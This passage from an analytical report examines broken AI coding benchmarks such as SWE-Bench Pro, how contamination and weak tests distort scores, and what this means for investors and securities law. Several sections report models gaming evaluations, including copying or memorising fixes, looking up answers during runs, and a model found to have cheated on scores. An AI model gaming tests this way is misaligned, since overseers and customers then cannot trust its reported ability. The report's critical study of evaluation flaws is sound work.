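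Contamination has the same effect in the formula as gaming because it also turns failures into passes. It also makes faulty tasks distort comparisons between models. A test that requires a function name the task never mentions lowers every honest score about equally, but a model that has memorized the name gains an unfair advantage.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but the recommendation lasted less than five months. When it made the recommendation, OpenAI had already found some contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, though the cases were rarer and milder than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

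In its second audit, OpenAI used an automatic filter to check the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks. The filter flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task with access to its code, and a researcher made the final decision. The researcher judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

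As with SWE-bench Verified, many of the faults cause correct work to fail. The Decoder describes a task from the Open Library project whose instructions call for one space while the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails. Other tests are too weak and let incomplete fixes pass. The two reviews disagreed most about weak tests, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agent review in 4.1%.

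OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the test in a post dated 8 July. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol the same week, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. It had something to gain from discrediting the test, because Anthropic had promoted a score of 80.3% on it the month before and OpenAI's Codex had done badly on it in Artificial Analysis' index. But others also found the test unreliable.

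Datacurve, which makes the rival test DeepSWE, had published its own audit of SWE-Bench Pro in May. It ran ten model configurations three times on each of 30 random tasks and had an AI judge decide whether each solution worked. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that SWE-Bench Pro passed wrong solutions in 8.5% of cases and failed correct ones in 24%. These add up to the overall error rate of about a third, so they appear to be shares of all the runs reviewed. If so, the average score in the sample was about 15 points too low, despite the copying that Datacurve also found. The estimate depends on an AI judge and only 30 tasks, and Datacurve has commercial interests of its own.

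An outsider with a list of the broken tasks could recalculate each model's score on the sound ones, which would settle much of the question of how scores and rankings change. But Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its findings without its verdict on each task.

### What a score of 80.3% must include

Some of the effect can be calculated without the list of broken tasks. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, even a model that solved every sound task would score only 70% on those alone. To reach 80.3%, it would also have to pass about 75 broken tasks, worth 10.3 points.

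The minimum depends on which review is right.

| Estimate of broken tasks | Sound tasks | Passes at 80.3% | Least number of passes on broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (agent review) | 531 | 587 | 56, or 7.7 points |
| 219 (30%) | 512 | 587 | 75, or 10.3 points |
| 249 (engineers) | 482 | 587 | 105, or 14.4 points |

An agent can pass a broken task honestly if the tests are too weak to catch incomplete work. If the leading model passed every task of that kind, it would still need 26 passes on the 170 tasks with other faults by the agent review's count, or 36 on 180 by the engineers' count. An honest model might manage that, since it would have to hit on the hidden requirement only about once in every five or six attempts. The reviewers may also have been too strict. If fewer than a fifth of the tasks were really broken, the leading model could have reached its score without passing any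 of them.

But these minimums assume a perfect record on the sound tasks. Under the 30% estimate, a model that solved 90% of the sound tasks would need to pass well over half of the broken ones. Lucky guesses explain that many passes less convincingly. The model might have memorized the fixes in training or looked them up during the run. On the Open Library task, an agent that uses two spaces when told to use one may have seen the answer, though it might also have copied the spacing from nearby code.

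We can't tell from the arithmetic alone which explanation is right. Cursor and the Center for AI Safety both closed the leaks in their re-runs, but neither included Fable 5, the model behind Anthropic's 80.3%. A list of the broken tasks Fable 5 passed would help, because a model that doesn't cheat should often pass the weakly tested ones and rarely pass the others.

The same arithmetic limits how much of the 57-point rise in scores the broken tasks can explain. Even if the early model failed every broken task and the later one passed them all, those tasks could account for at most 34 points by the engineers' count. At least 23 points therefore came from sound tasks, though some of those passes could be copied too.

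### The 24% of rankings that changed

Daniel Kang, who criticized agent benchmarks before the Berkeley audit, said in his talk *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* that correcting SWE-bench Verified changes about 24% of its leaderboard rankings. The figure comes from *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a paper Kang co-wrote. *UTBoost* looked for tests that let incorrect code pass, a fault that OpenAI's first audit was likely to miss.

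The researchers had GPT-4o write extra tests for each task and ran them on both the original programmer's fix and the agents' patches. When a patch behaved differently from the programmer's fix, two of them checked by hand whether the old tests had been too weak. One task is to make a curve-fitting function in Seaborn, a charting library, handle missing data. The original test covers only the case where both inputs have gaps. A patch from an IBM agent passed that test but crashed when only one input had a gap.

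The extra tests exposed 26 tasks with weak tests and 92 faulty patches. The program that reads the test results had also misread some test names in more than half of the tasks, and repairing it exposed 79 wrongly accepted patches. In total, the corrections removed 169 passes from 45 leaderboard entries, and 11 entries (24.4%) changed rank.

A quarter of the rankings changed, but the scores barely moved. Entries lost about 0.75 points on average, or fewer than four passes out of 500 tasks, and none lost more than 1.6 points. Ranks changed only between entries that had been at most 0.8 points apart, some of which had been tied. At the top, Amazon's agent fell from 55.0% to 53.6% and devlo, a competitor, fell from 54.2% to 53.6%, so the two tied for first place.

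With 500 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so gaps of 0.8 points were already too small to rank the agents reliably. The 24% therefore reflects how crowded the leaderboard was as much as the faults. The leaderboard dates from December 2024, so the study can't show how much recent models gain from weak tests. The study could add tests only to tasks that at least one agent had passed, but a task that no agent passed can't have inflated any scores.

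Other benchmarks had much larger errors. In his blog post *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, Kang reports that OSWorld underestimated agents' performance by 28 percentage points because some tasks relied on websites that had since changed. WebArena's errors were between 1.6 and 5.2 points. On τ-bench, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, because the right response to some requests is to leave the booking unchanged. A model that attempts the tasks and fails can therefore score lower than a program that does nothing.

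### When a ranking changes for other reasons

Rankings can also change for reasons other than repairs to a benchmark. GPT-5.4 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 4.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, according to the companies' own figures. In re-runs by CAIS, Opus led by 56.7% to 50.5% when both models used the same plain scaffold. Opus's lead shrank to two points, within the margin of error, when GPT-5.4 used OpenAI's Codex scaffold instead.

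For some models, the scaffold affected scores more than the leaks did. With the leaks closed, GPT-5.4 mini scored 38.3% in the plain scaffold and 50.7% in Codex, a difference of 12.4 points. Its Codex score was only 3.7 points below the one OpenAI had published. The Codex score would be more useful to a buyer who plans to use Codex, while someone comparing bare models might prefer the plain-scaffold score.

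Rankings can also change when a benchmark's makers replace it with a harder version. In October, Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, published results for six models on two versions of its benchmark. The newer version's tasks need larger changes to the code, and its marking is stricter.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
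| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) ranks five of the six models in the same order relative to each other on both versions, although their scores fell by 9 to 23 points. The sixth, Cognition's own SWE-2, dropped from third place to last. Cognition may have tuned SWE-2 to work resembling the older tasks, or the model may simply perform badly on larger changes.

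The gaps between models changed more than their order did. Grok 4.7 was 7 points behind Opus 5.5 on the old version and almost 17 behind on the new one. Nobody could have predicted the second gap from the first, so a seven-point lead is weak evidence of how two models will compare on harder work.

### Hardt on what benchmarks can support

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, thinks this pattern is normal. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he argues that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks because they often stay the same on new data when the scores change.

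Hardt's evidence comes from image recognition in the 2010s, when researchers competed for years on ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures. Models that did better on ImageNet generally did better on other collections too. Researchers later built a deliberately different collection, ImageNot, from messy web data and trained the main models of the period on it from scratch. The models' accuracy changed, but their ranking stayed the same. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because researchers ignored the textbook advice to keep test data locked away and still made real progress.

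Hardt does not think this reassurance extends to today's language models. In the ImageNot experiment, every model learned from the same data. Companies now train on huge and largely undisclosed collections of text, so one model may have had much more practice for a test than another. This is like the example of models A and B, except that the problem is unequal preparation instead of cheating. Hardt's remedy is to give every model the same extra training on the relevant kind of task before testing it. That would be fairer, but outsiders can do it only with models whose makers allow further training. It would also measure how well a model can learn the task, not how well the product on sale performs.

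Combining many tests into one ranking creates another problem. Hardt compares this to an election in which each test votes on the order of the models. Every method of combining the votes has faults, and the more varied the tests, the more sensitive the ranking is to irrelevant changes. For example, adding a weak model can change which of the strongest models comes first. A company may top a combined index partly because of which other models and tests the index includes.

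Models are also harder to evaluate once they are as capable as the people or programs marking them. Model judges tend to favour their own answers. Statistical corrections based on a small number of human marks can help, but Hardt says that for the newest models even the best correction is worth no more than doubling the number of human marks. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he believes benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed.

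Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and certificate* makes a related distinction between two uses of a score. A developer may only need a relative score, to tell whether the latest version of a model is better than the last. Someone deciding whether a system is safe to allow needs an absolute score, which measures the level the system has reached. If a benchmark has a constant error, the developer can still use it to compare versions, but the same error could lead the other person to approve a system that falls short.

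The evidence from agent benchmarks mostly fits Hardt's account. Weak tests in SWE-bench Verified affected the entries about equally and changed the order only of those that were nearly tied. Copying on SWE-Bench Pro varied much more between models. In Datacurve's sample, it accounted for about 18% of Claude Opus 4.7's passes and 25% of Opus 4.6's, but none of GPT-5.4's or GPT-5.5's. A flaw that favors one company's models this much can reverse a close ranking, although the advantage is smaller than these percentages suggest if those models could have solved many of the copied tasks without copying.

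### Ability shown without a benchmark

Even without benchmark scores, there is good evidence that the leading models are highly capable. In October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, a part of particle physics, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted it the following month, as Dan Kagan-Kans reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026). In November, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a famous problem in optimisation. Sophie Huiberts, who works in that field, writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026) that the proof passed a check in Lean, a program that checks each logical step.

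The usual doubts about benchmark scores apply much less here. A model could not have memorised or looked up a solution that nobody had found. A proof checker is also much harder to exploit than a typical evaluation harness, and anyone with the files can rerun it. People still have to confirm that the statement in the file is the one mathematicians care about, much as a benchmark's makers have to confirm that a test matches its task.

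But a proof is a single success, and companies choose which successes to announce. It does not show how often the system fails, what an attempt costs or whether the model on sale can do the same. It also does not show which of two companies has the better programming agent, and errors of a few points matter most in close comparisons of that kind.

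## Whether investors rely on benchmark scores

Investors look at benchmark scores, but there is little evidence that scores determine the price of an established AI company. One published valuation of Anthropic includes a SWE-Bench Pro score, but its price is based on revenue and costs. A false score could do far more damage at a young company with no sales, because investors have less information to judge it by, but the evidence about such companies is mostly anecdotal.

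Buntz's remark that investors use leaderboard numbers to justify valuations could be true in several ways. Investors may read a score and pay more because of it. Customers may choose a model for its score, and investors may then pay more because of the sales. Scores may also create a general belief about which company is ahead, which can reach investors who never look at the scores. If a score is later corrected, an investor who relied on it directly can revise the price, but a customer who has built software around the model may keep paying for it.

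### A valuation that quotes a score

One analyst, Rolfes (2026), used a benchmark score in *Anthropic*, a research note for the financial data company PitchBook. He published it on 9 June 2026, days after Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Private investors had valued the company at $965 billion, and Rolfes asked what would justify that price.

He graded five AI companies out of 10 on five weighted criteria. Anthropic's overall grade was 8.2, made up as follows.

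| Criterion | Weight | Anthropic's grade | Points contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue quality | 25% | 9.2 | 2.3 |
| Moat durability | 20% | 9.0 | 1.8 |
| Governance | 20% | 8.0 | 1.6 |
| Capital efficiency | 20% | 6.5 | 1.3 |
| Independence in computing | 15% | 8.0 | 1.2 |

Rolfes discusses the benchmark under moat durability, which is how well a company can stop rivals from taking its customers. He cites a SWE-Bench Pro score of 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, against 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and calls the test the one most correlated with real programming performance. But he adds that "the moat is not the benchmark". In his view, a benchmark lead has a half-life of six to 12 months, while the cost of switching suppliers lasts. He puts more weight on Claude Code, which he says brings in $2.5 billion a year and has 54% of the enterprise coding market.

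If Rolfes had known that OpenAI would disown SWE-Bench Pro a month later, and had cut Anthropic's moat grade from 9 to 7, its overall grade would have dropped only from 8.2 to 7.8. Even a moat grade of zero would have left it at 6.4, ahead of OpenAI's 4.8. Copying may not have inflated the score he quoted, since Opus 4.8 got 73.0% in Cursor's re-run with the leaks closed, though the two set-ups may have differed.

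Benchmarks play no part in Rolfes's price calculation, which depends heavily on gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as computing. He estimates that Anthropic would be worth $180 billion to $290 billion with a margin below 35%, $550 billion to $875 billion with a margin of 40% to 50% (his main estimate), and $1.15 trillion to $1.65 trillion with a margin above 55%. To justify a price of $965 billion, Anthropic would need a margin of 40% to 50% and revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. The lower revenue figure is about seven times its annual revenue rate in mid-2026.

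Benchmark scores could influence the price through the 2030 revenue forecast, which nobody can check. An analyst who thinks Anthropic has the best programming model will probably expect it to sell more. So benchmarks may have affected the result even though the formula doesn't include one. One research note also can't show how the people who bought the shares decided what to pay.

### What Anthropic told investors

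Anthropic made its own case in an S-1 that became public in October 2026. A company files an S-1 before it sells shares to the US public, and can be sued if the document misleads investors. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts about 69,800 words on risks, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public. The risk discussion runs to 90 pages, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk as it prepares* (2026).

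The risks that drew attention in Anthropic's S-1 were much larger than a few points on a benchmark. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warned its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Her headline also lists the Pentagon and the reputation of chief executive Dario Amodei.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, draws ten main points from a close reading of the filing. They concern safety, control of the company, growth, cash and computing contracts, and none is about a benchmark score. The list reflects what he thought mattered and doesn't cover the whole filing. But he regularly reviews models' system cards, so he would be more likely than most readers to notice an important score.

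One of his points is that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company told investors it would lose to its rivals if that plan failed. Investors therefore have to judge whether Anthropic's models will stay competitive, and benchmarks are one of the few public ways to compare them.

The finances make that judgment more important. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) gives later figures from a November filing. In the third quarter, Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge on convertible notes. It had also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is more than 13 years of revenue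 at the third quarter's rate.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) puts the company's value after the first day at roughly $1.75 trillion, above the top of Rolfes's most optimistic range. Revenue had grown since June, but the valuation was still about 26 times the third quarter's annualised revenue, so most of it depended on future sales. Investors could have accepted such a price because they believed Anthropic's models were the best, or because of its record of growth.

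### Share prices around model releases

Market reactions could be better evidence than an analyst's note because they show what investors did with their money. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) studied share prices around 29 model releases by leading AI companies and 36 by others.

The researchers used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 400 models and handles about 2% of the world's AI use. They combined weekly growth in usage, spending and active users into one measure of demand for AI. They then estimated how closely each listed company's share price had moved with that measure, and compared the fifth of companies with the strongest link to the fifth with the weakest.

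In the five days around a leading company's release, the most exposed group did 1.7% better than the least exposed. Adjusting for other known influences on returns, such as company size and recent price trends, reduced the gap to 0.9%, which was only weakly significant. Releases by other AI companies had smaller effects.

These results show that the market responds to important models, but they don't show whether it responds to the models' scores. A release includes a new product, new prices, demonstrations and a results table, and investors could have reacted to any of them. Most of the companies in the study don't make AI models, so the results mainly concern companies that might gain or lose by using AI. Exposure was most positive in retail, for example. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares during the study period, which ended in April 2026.

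Release weeks account for only part of the pattern. The most exposed companies did better by an average of 0.60% a week over the whole period, and by 0.34% when Borri and colleagues left out the weeks with leading releases. Investors were apparently also learning about AI from other sources, or being paid for taking a risk connected with it.

Borri and colleagues also cite earlier work by Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, which found that after ChatGPT launched, shares of the companies whose work was most exposed to the technology gained about 5% relative to those of the least exposed. OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a free product that anyone could try, without a table of benchmark scores, so investors did not need a score to react strongly.

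To isolate the effect of a score, researchers would need a day on which the score changed but the model didn't. This happened when Anthropic lowered several scores for Opus 4.6 after finding that the model had cheated, and when OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-Bench Pro in July, but neither company's shares were publicly traded at the time. Researchers can now look for reactions in Anthropic's share price, though a small one would be hard to detect because the price has been volatile. The shares rose 17% on the first day and, according to Terrats in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026), fell below the offer price within a week.

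### Whether scores win customers

Benchmarks have long helped buyers. *More than Marketing?* (2024) traces them to tests of computer hardware, which people used to choose from a growing range of machines. It cites Lewis and Crews, who distinguished government agencies, which had to compare suppliers fairly and thoroughly, from private buyers, who could settle for cheaper and less rigorous tests.

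Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers at large companies, which found that they now routinely consider outside benchmark scores when choosing a model. He adds that scores appear in sales presentations and executive briefings, so they can influence a manager who has never looked at a leaderboard. This is the best available evidence that scores affect sales, but it doesn't show how much weight buyers give them. If a company uses scores only to decide which models to try, a false score will get a weak model a trial but not necessarily a contract.

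Anthropic's third quarter suggests that good scores are not enough to keep sales growing at the same pace. The company promoted Fable 5's high score on SWE-Bench Pro in June, but its quarterly revenue growth fell from about 144% to about 47%, according to Fortune. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to a period when its models compared poorly with rivals' in practical use. He says people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, although Opus 4.8 led Rolfes's benchmark comparison. He also mentions customers' concerns about how long Fable retains their data, and a possible seasonal dip. Growth of 47% in three months is still very fast, and nobody knows what it would have been with lower scores.

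Existing customers may provide better evidence of a model's value than new ones. Rolfes estimates Anthropic's net revenue retention at 140%, which means that customers from a year earlier now spend 40% more in total. They probably would not do that if the model scored well but worked badly. But Rolfes warns that sales through Amazon and Google may inflate the estimate. The number of customers spending more than $1 million a year had also doubled in two months, so about half of them had reached that level only recently, with little time to become disappointed.

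An honest score can also mislead a customer. Gans (2026) argues in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* that one overall score is not enough, because an organisation needs to know how well a system does on each kind of task. Suppose 75% of a benchmark's tasks are routine and 25% are unusual. Model X solves 95% of the routine tasks and 35% of the unusual ones, while model Y solves 85% and 65%. Both score 80%. For a customer whose work is half routine and half unusual, X would succeed 65% of the time and Y 75%. Gans wants AI companies to publish results by type of task so that customers can make this calculation.

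Customers may also find it hard to tell what they gain from a model after they buy it. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. If both figures applied to the same programmers, each release would involve more than twice as much coding activity as before.

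More activity can still be useful. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that programmers later reversed did not rise. That is some evidence that quality held up, but it doesn't show that the firm sold more software.

SWE-bench and similar tests grade individual code changes, and AI seems to have increased these much more than finished products. A model could therefore earn its score honestly and make a customer's programmers visibly busier without adding much to the customer's sales. This weakens the argument that investors can ignore scores and look at revenue instead. What customers pay depends partly on what they expect to gain. If those gains don't arrive, customers may cut their spending, and investors who relied on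 revenue would lose money too.

### Beliefs about who is ahead

Benchmark scores may influence the most investors by shaping general opinion. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) argue that press releases and company blog posts have replaced peer-reviewed papers as the main way to compare AI models, and that the selected results in these posts now largely define the state of the art for researchers and the public. An investor could come to believe that one company is ahead without knowing which test that belief is based on.

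But people also judge which AI company is ahead by its customers and money, sometimes more than by its benchmark scores. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, and credited the lead mostly to Anthropic's early focus on business customers. It also warned that the lead might not last, because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion.

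Some evidence suggests that opinions about model quality affect prices before sales figures arrive. Anthropic's implied value on prediction markets fell only about 4% after it reported slower growth in the third quarter. Mowshowitz thinks the drop was small because traders already knew that its models had been doing less well in practice. If he is right, the price already reflected traders' opinion of the models, which came mostly from people's experience of using them. No one has separated the effect of that experience from the effect of published scores.

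### Companies with little revenue

A benchmark score could matter much more for a start-up with no product, because investors have no sales or customer experience to judge. *Benchmark Mineability and the Financing of AI Innovation* (Chan, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, examines the link between benchmarks and funding. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why an easily gamed test could change who gets money.

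Suppose an investor thinks there is a 20% chance that a start-up has a strong model. The company is worth $5 billion if the model is strong and $0.5 billion if it is weak. A strong model has a 90% chance of reaching an impressive score, and a weak one has a chance q, whether through gaming, contamination or luck. After seeing the score, the investor should put the probability that the model is strong at:

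(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8q)

An established company could have the same two possible values, but the investor is already 95% sure from its sales that its model is strong. The table shows what each company is worth, on average, after it reports the impressive score.

| Chance that a weak model reaches the score (q) | Start-up: chance its model is strong | Start-up: value | Established company: value |
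|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 82% | $4.2 billion | $5.0 billion |
| 30% | 43% | $2.4 billion | $4.9 billion |
| 90% | 20% | $1.4 billion | $4.8 billion |

When q is 90%, a weak model is as likely to reach the score as a strong one, so the score doesn't help the investor tell them apart. The established company loses little value even then. But the start-up's value falls by more than 40% when q rises from 5% to 30%, even if its own score is honest. An easily gamed test can make it harder for a good company to raise money. It can also lead investors to overpay, because an investor who assumes q is 5% when it is really 30% will pay $4.2 billion for a company worth $2.4 billion on average.

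The Berkeley hack rates show that q could be very high on some benchmarks if weak companies chose to cheat. A company can also raise its score legitimately by concentrating on the kind of work a public test covers. Truong, Wang and colleagues model this behaviour in *Strategic Evaluation*. Outside testers can cover only some of the abilities that matter to society, while developers often have private tests and know more about their models' strengths than the testers do. Market pressure gives developers a reason to specialise in what public leaderboards reward.

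Cognition is the clearest example of a young company that gained attention with a score. In March 2024, it launched Devin with a score of 13.86% on SWE-bench, about seven times the previous best. By September 2025, investors valued Cognition at $10.2 billion. The score probably helped it attract customers and investors early on, but 18 months later investors had much more to consider, so the valuation doesn't show what they would have paid for the score alone.

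Investors can also pay a great deal for a company without any sales. Rolfes lists Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, at $32 billion with no revenue. He graded it only 2.3 out of 10 on the business qualities he measured, so the price was clearly not based on those. Sutskever's reputation is a more likely explanation. In *What Separates the AI Winners and Losers*, Palazzolo recalls that investors often justified bets on start-ups by saying a founder had been a lead author of Meta's Llama paper or a star PhD student at Stanford.

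According to Future Nexus, a small business publication, investors also have little historical data for valuing AI start-ups, whereas they have decades of it for new companies in consumer goods, banking or construction. This could make benchmark scores more attractive as rare hard evidence, or it could lead investors to rely on reputation and ignore scores, as some seem to have done.

Companies that have a model to test but few paying customers therefore probably have the most to gain from a false score. Poolside, for example, might have published one if its staff had not caught Laguna M.1 copying fixes. An investor could also catch a false score by trying the model on new tasks before investing, as a careful customer would before buying. None of the cases here involves an investor who invested because of a score that later proved false, so the argument that start-ups are the most exposed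 rests mainly on how little else investors have to judge them by.

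## When a benchmark claim would mislead in law

In the United States, a company would run a serious legal risk by publishing a score it knows its model got by cheating, but probably not by accurately reporting a score on a flawed test. Both judgments rest on general rules, because no known lawsuit from 2025 or 2026 depends on a published benchmark score. The closest precedent is a case about the accuracy of a tool for detecting AI-written text.

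### What an investor would have to prove

The main rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, covers shares in private companies as well as listed ones. An investor who sues under it must prove that the company made a false or misleading statement, that the statement was material, and that the company knew it was misleading or was reckless about it. The investor must also have relied on the statement and lost money because of it.

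A literally true statement can still mislead. If the harness marked 400 of 500 tasks as solved, "our agent scored 80%" accurately reports the harness's result, even if the agent copied many of the answers. In Macquarie v. Moab Partners (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that a half-truth can break the rule, although pure silence does not count as a false statement.

*The First Real Test*, a survey of technology fraud cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes a video released by the vehicle maker Nikola, in which a prototype seemed to be driving along a road but was actually rolling downhill. Nikola paid $125 million to settle with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the sale of shares, over this and other claims, without admitting or denying the findings. A score earned by copying is more like that video than an invented number, because the run really happened,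 but not in the way people would assume.

A statement is material if a reasonable investor would weigh it in a decision. Anthropic's quarter-point corrections to Opus 4.6's BrowseComp scores would almost certainly be too small to be material. A 20-point error could easily be material at a start-up with no sales, but even a large error might not be at a company with billions in revenue. Rolfes's valuation of Anthropic, for example, barely depends on the score it quotes.

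The company's state of mind is often the hardest thing to prove. Most courts define recklessness as an extreme departure from ordinary care, where the danger was so obvious that the company must have known about it. At the start of a case, an investor has to set out facts that make fraud at least as likely as any innocent explanation. The investor usually has to do this without the company's internal documents, which investors can demand only if the judge lets the case go ahead.

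Investors can prove reliance more easily when the shares trade on a stock exchange. Since Basic v. Levinson in 1988, courts have generally presumed that the market price reflects public statements, so someone who bought at that price relied on them indirectly. Investors in a private company, such as OpenAI, have to show that the score influenced them personally. Investors must also show that they lost money because the truth came out. If a share falls 10% on a day when the company both corrects a score and reports weak sales, the investor has to show how much of the fall came from the correction.

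Companies often defend a statement as puffery, meaning praise so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. "Our most intelligent model yet" is probably puffery, but "80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro" is a statement of fact. A claim to have the world's best model for operating a computer falls in between, and a results table beside the claim makes it look more factual. Quinn Emanuel advises companies to take particular care with "concrete, verifiable metrics".

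### Stricter liability for a prospectus

The rules are stricter for the documents a company files to sell shares to the public. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, investors can recover losses from the company if its registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contained a material error. The company is liable even if the mistake was honest, but directors and banks can avoid liability by showing that they investigated properly.

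| Legal route | State of mind required | Reliance required | Loss required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor's fraud suit (Rule 10b-5) | Knowledge or recklessness | Yes | Yes |
| SEC fraud case (Rule 10b-5) | Knowledge or recklessness | No | No |
| SEC case over the sale of shares (section 17(a)) | Carelessness can be enough | No | No |
| Investor's suit over a prospectus (section 11) | None, for the company | Usually not | Yes, but the company must prove any other cause |
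| Federal Trade Commission case over advertising | None | No | No |

Section 11 covers only what is in the filing, so it normally doesn't cover a score that appears only on a launch page. Companies therefore have a good reason to leave scores out of a prospectus or describe them cautiously. The consultancy Charles River Associates counted 87 class actions over AI-related statements between 2021 and early 2026, 22 of which included a section 11 claim (*AI-related securities litigation*, 2026).

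### Evidence before the claim

Customers have a different protection. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, requires a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim about a product before making it. A company that guesses a figure breaks this rule even if the figure turns out to be right. If an advertisement says that tests prove something, the company must have tests that prove it.

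The FTC applied this rule to Workado, a small Arizona company that sold an AI Content Detector, mainly to marketers and writers. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, quotes advertisements that promised 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, Claude and other systems. Students in Norway, not Workado, had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis. They had designed it to detect machine-written academic text and had published their test results.

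The 98.3% figure was measured on academic text. On other kinds of writing, some by humans and some by AI, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it caught only 53.2% of the AI-written passages. Workado had not itself tested the model on the marketing copy its customers submitted. The FTC alleged that the claim was false, misleading or unsubstantiated when Workado made it.

Workado settled with the FTC. The proposed terms, set out in *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (FTC, 2025), required evidence "sufficient in quantity, quality, and timeliness" for any future claim about how well such a product works. Workado also had to keep that evidence and tell customers about the settlement, but the terms did not include a fine. The FTC approved the final order 3–0.

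Many launch tables could have the same problem. A score of 80% on SWE-bench Verified would not by itself support the claim that a model "fixes 80% of your bugs", because the test doesn't measure how the model performs on a customer's own work. AI companies are safer than Workado was as long as they name the test and don't promise the same result elsewhere. The Workado case is a limited guide because no court decided it. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) that standards for evidence of AI performance were still developing, but would probably require information about how a company tested and trained its model.

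### What the SEC has punished

The SEC's first cases over exaggerated AI claims, in March 2024, were against two investment advisers, and neither case involved a test score. Delphia claimed to use AI to predict which companies were "about to make it big", and Global Predictions called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. Quinn Emanuel reports that they paid $225,000 and $175,000, again without admitting or denying the findings.

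Kubient, an advertising company, made a claim much closer to a benchmark score. It sold KAI, software meant to detect fake views of online advertisements. According to the Justice Department, chief executive Paul Roberts added a claim to Kubient's registration statements that KAI was catching about 300% more fraud than the tools its clients already used. Roberts knew that Kubient had never received the data needed to measure this. The SEC (2024) alleged that he fabricated the test reports and that investors put in more than $30 million.

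Roberts pleaded guilty and received a prison sentence of a year and a day. But the case doesn't show that a false performance figure alone would be enough for a conviction, because Kubient had also reported false revenue from the same supposed test. That revenue was more than 90% of the company's total when it went public, according to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from SEC Fraud Charges*.

In April 2025, the SEC and prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, who had raised more than $40 million from private investors. He allegedly told them that AI completed 93% to 97% of purchases without human help. Prosecutors say the rate was effectively zero and that contractors in the Philippines placed the orders by hand. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) describes an allegation that Saniger had engineers standing by during demonstrations to complete test purchases.

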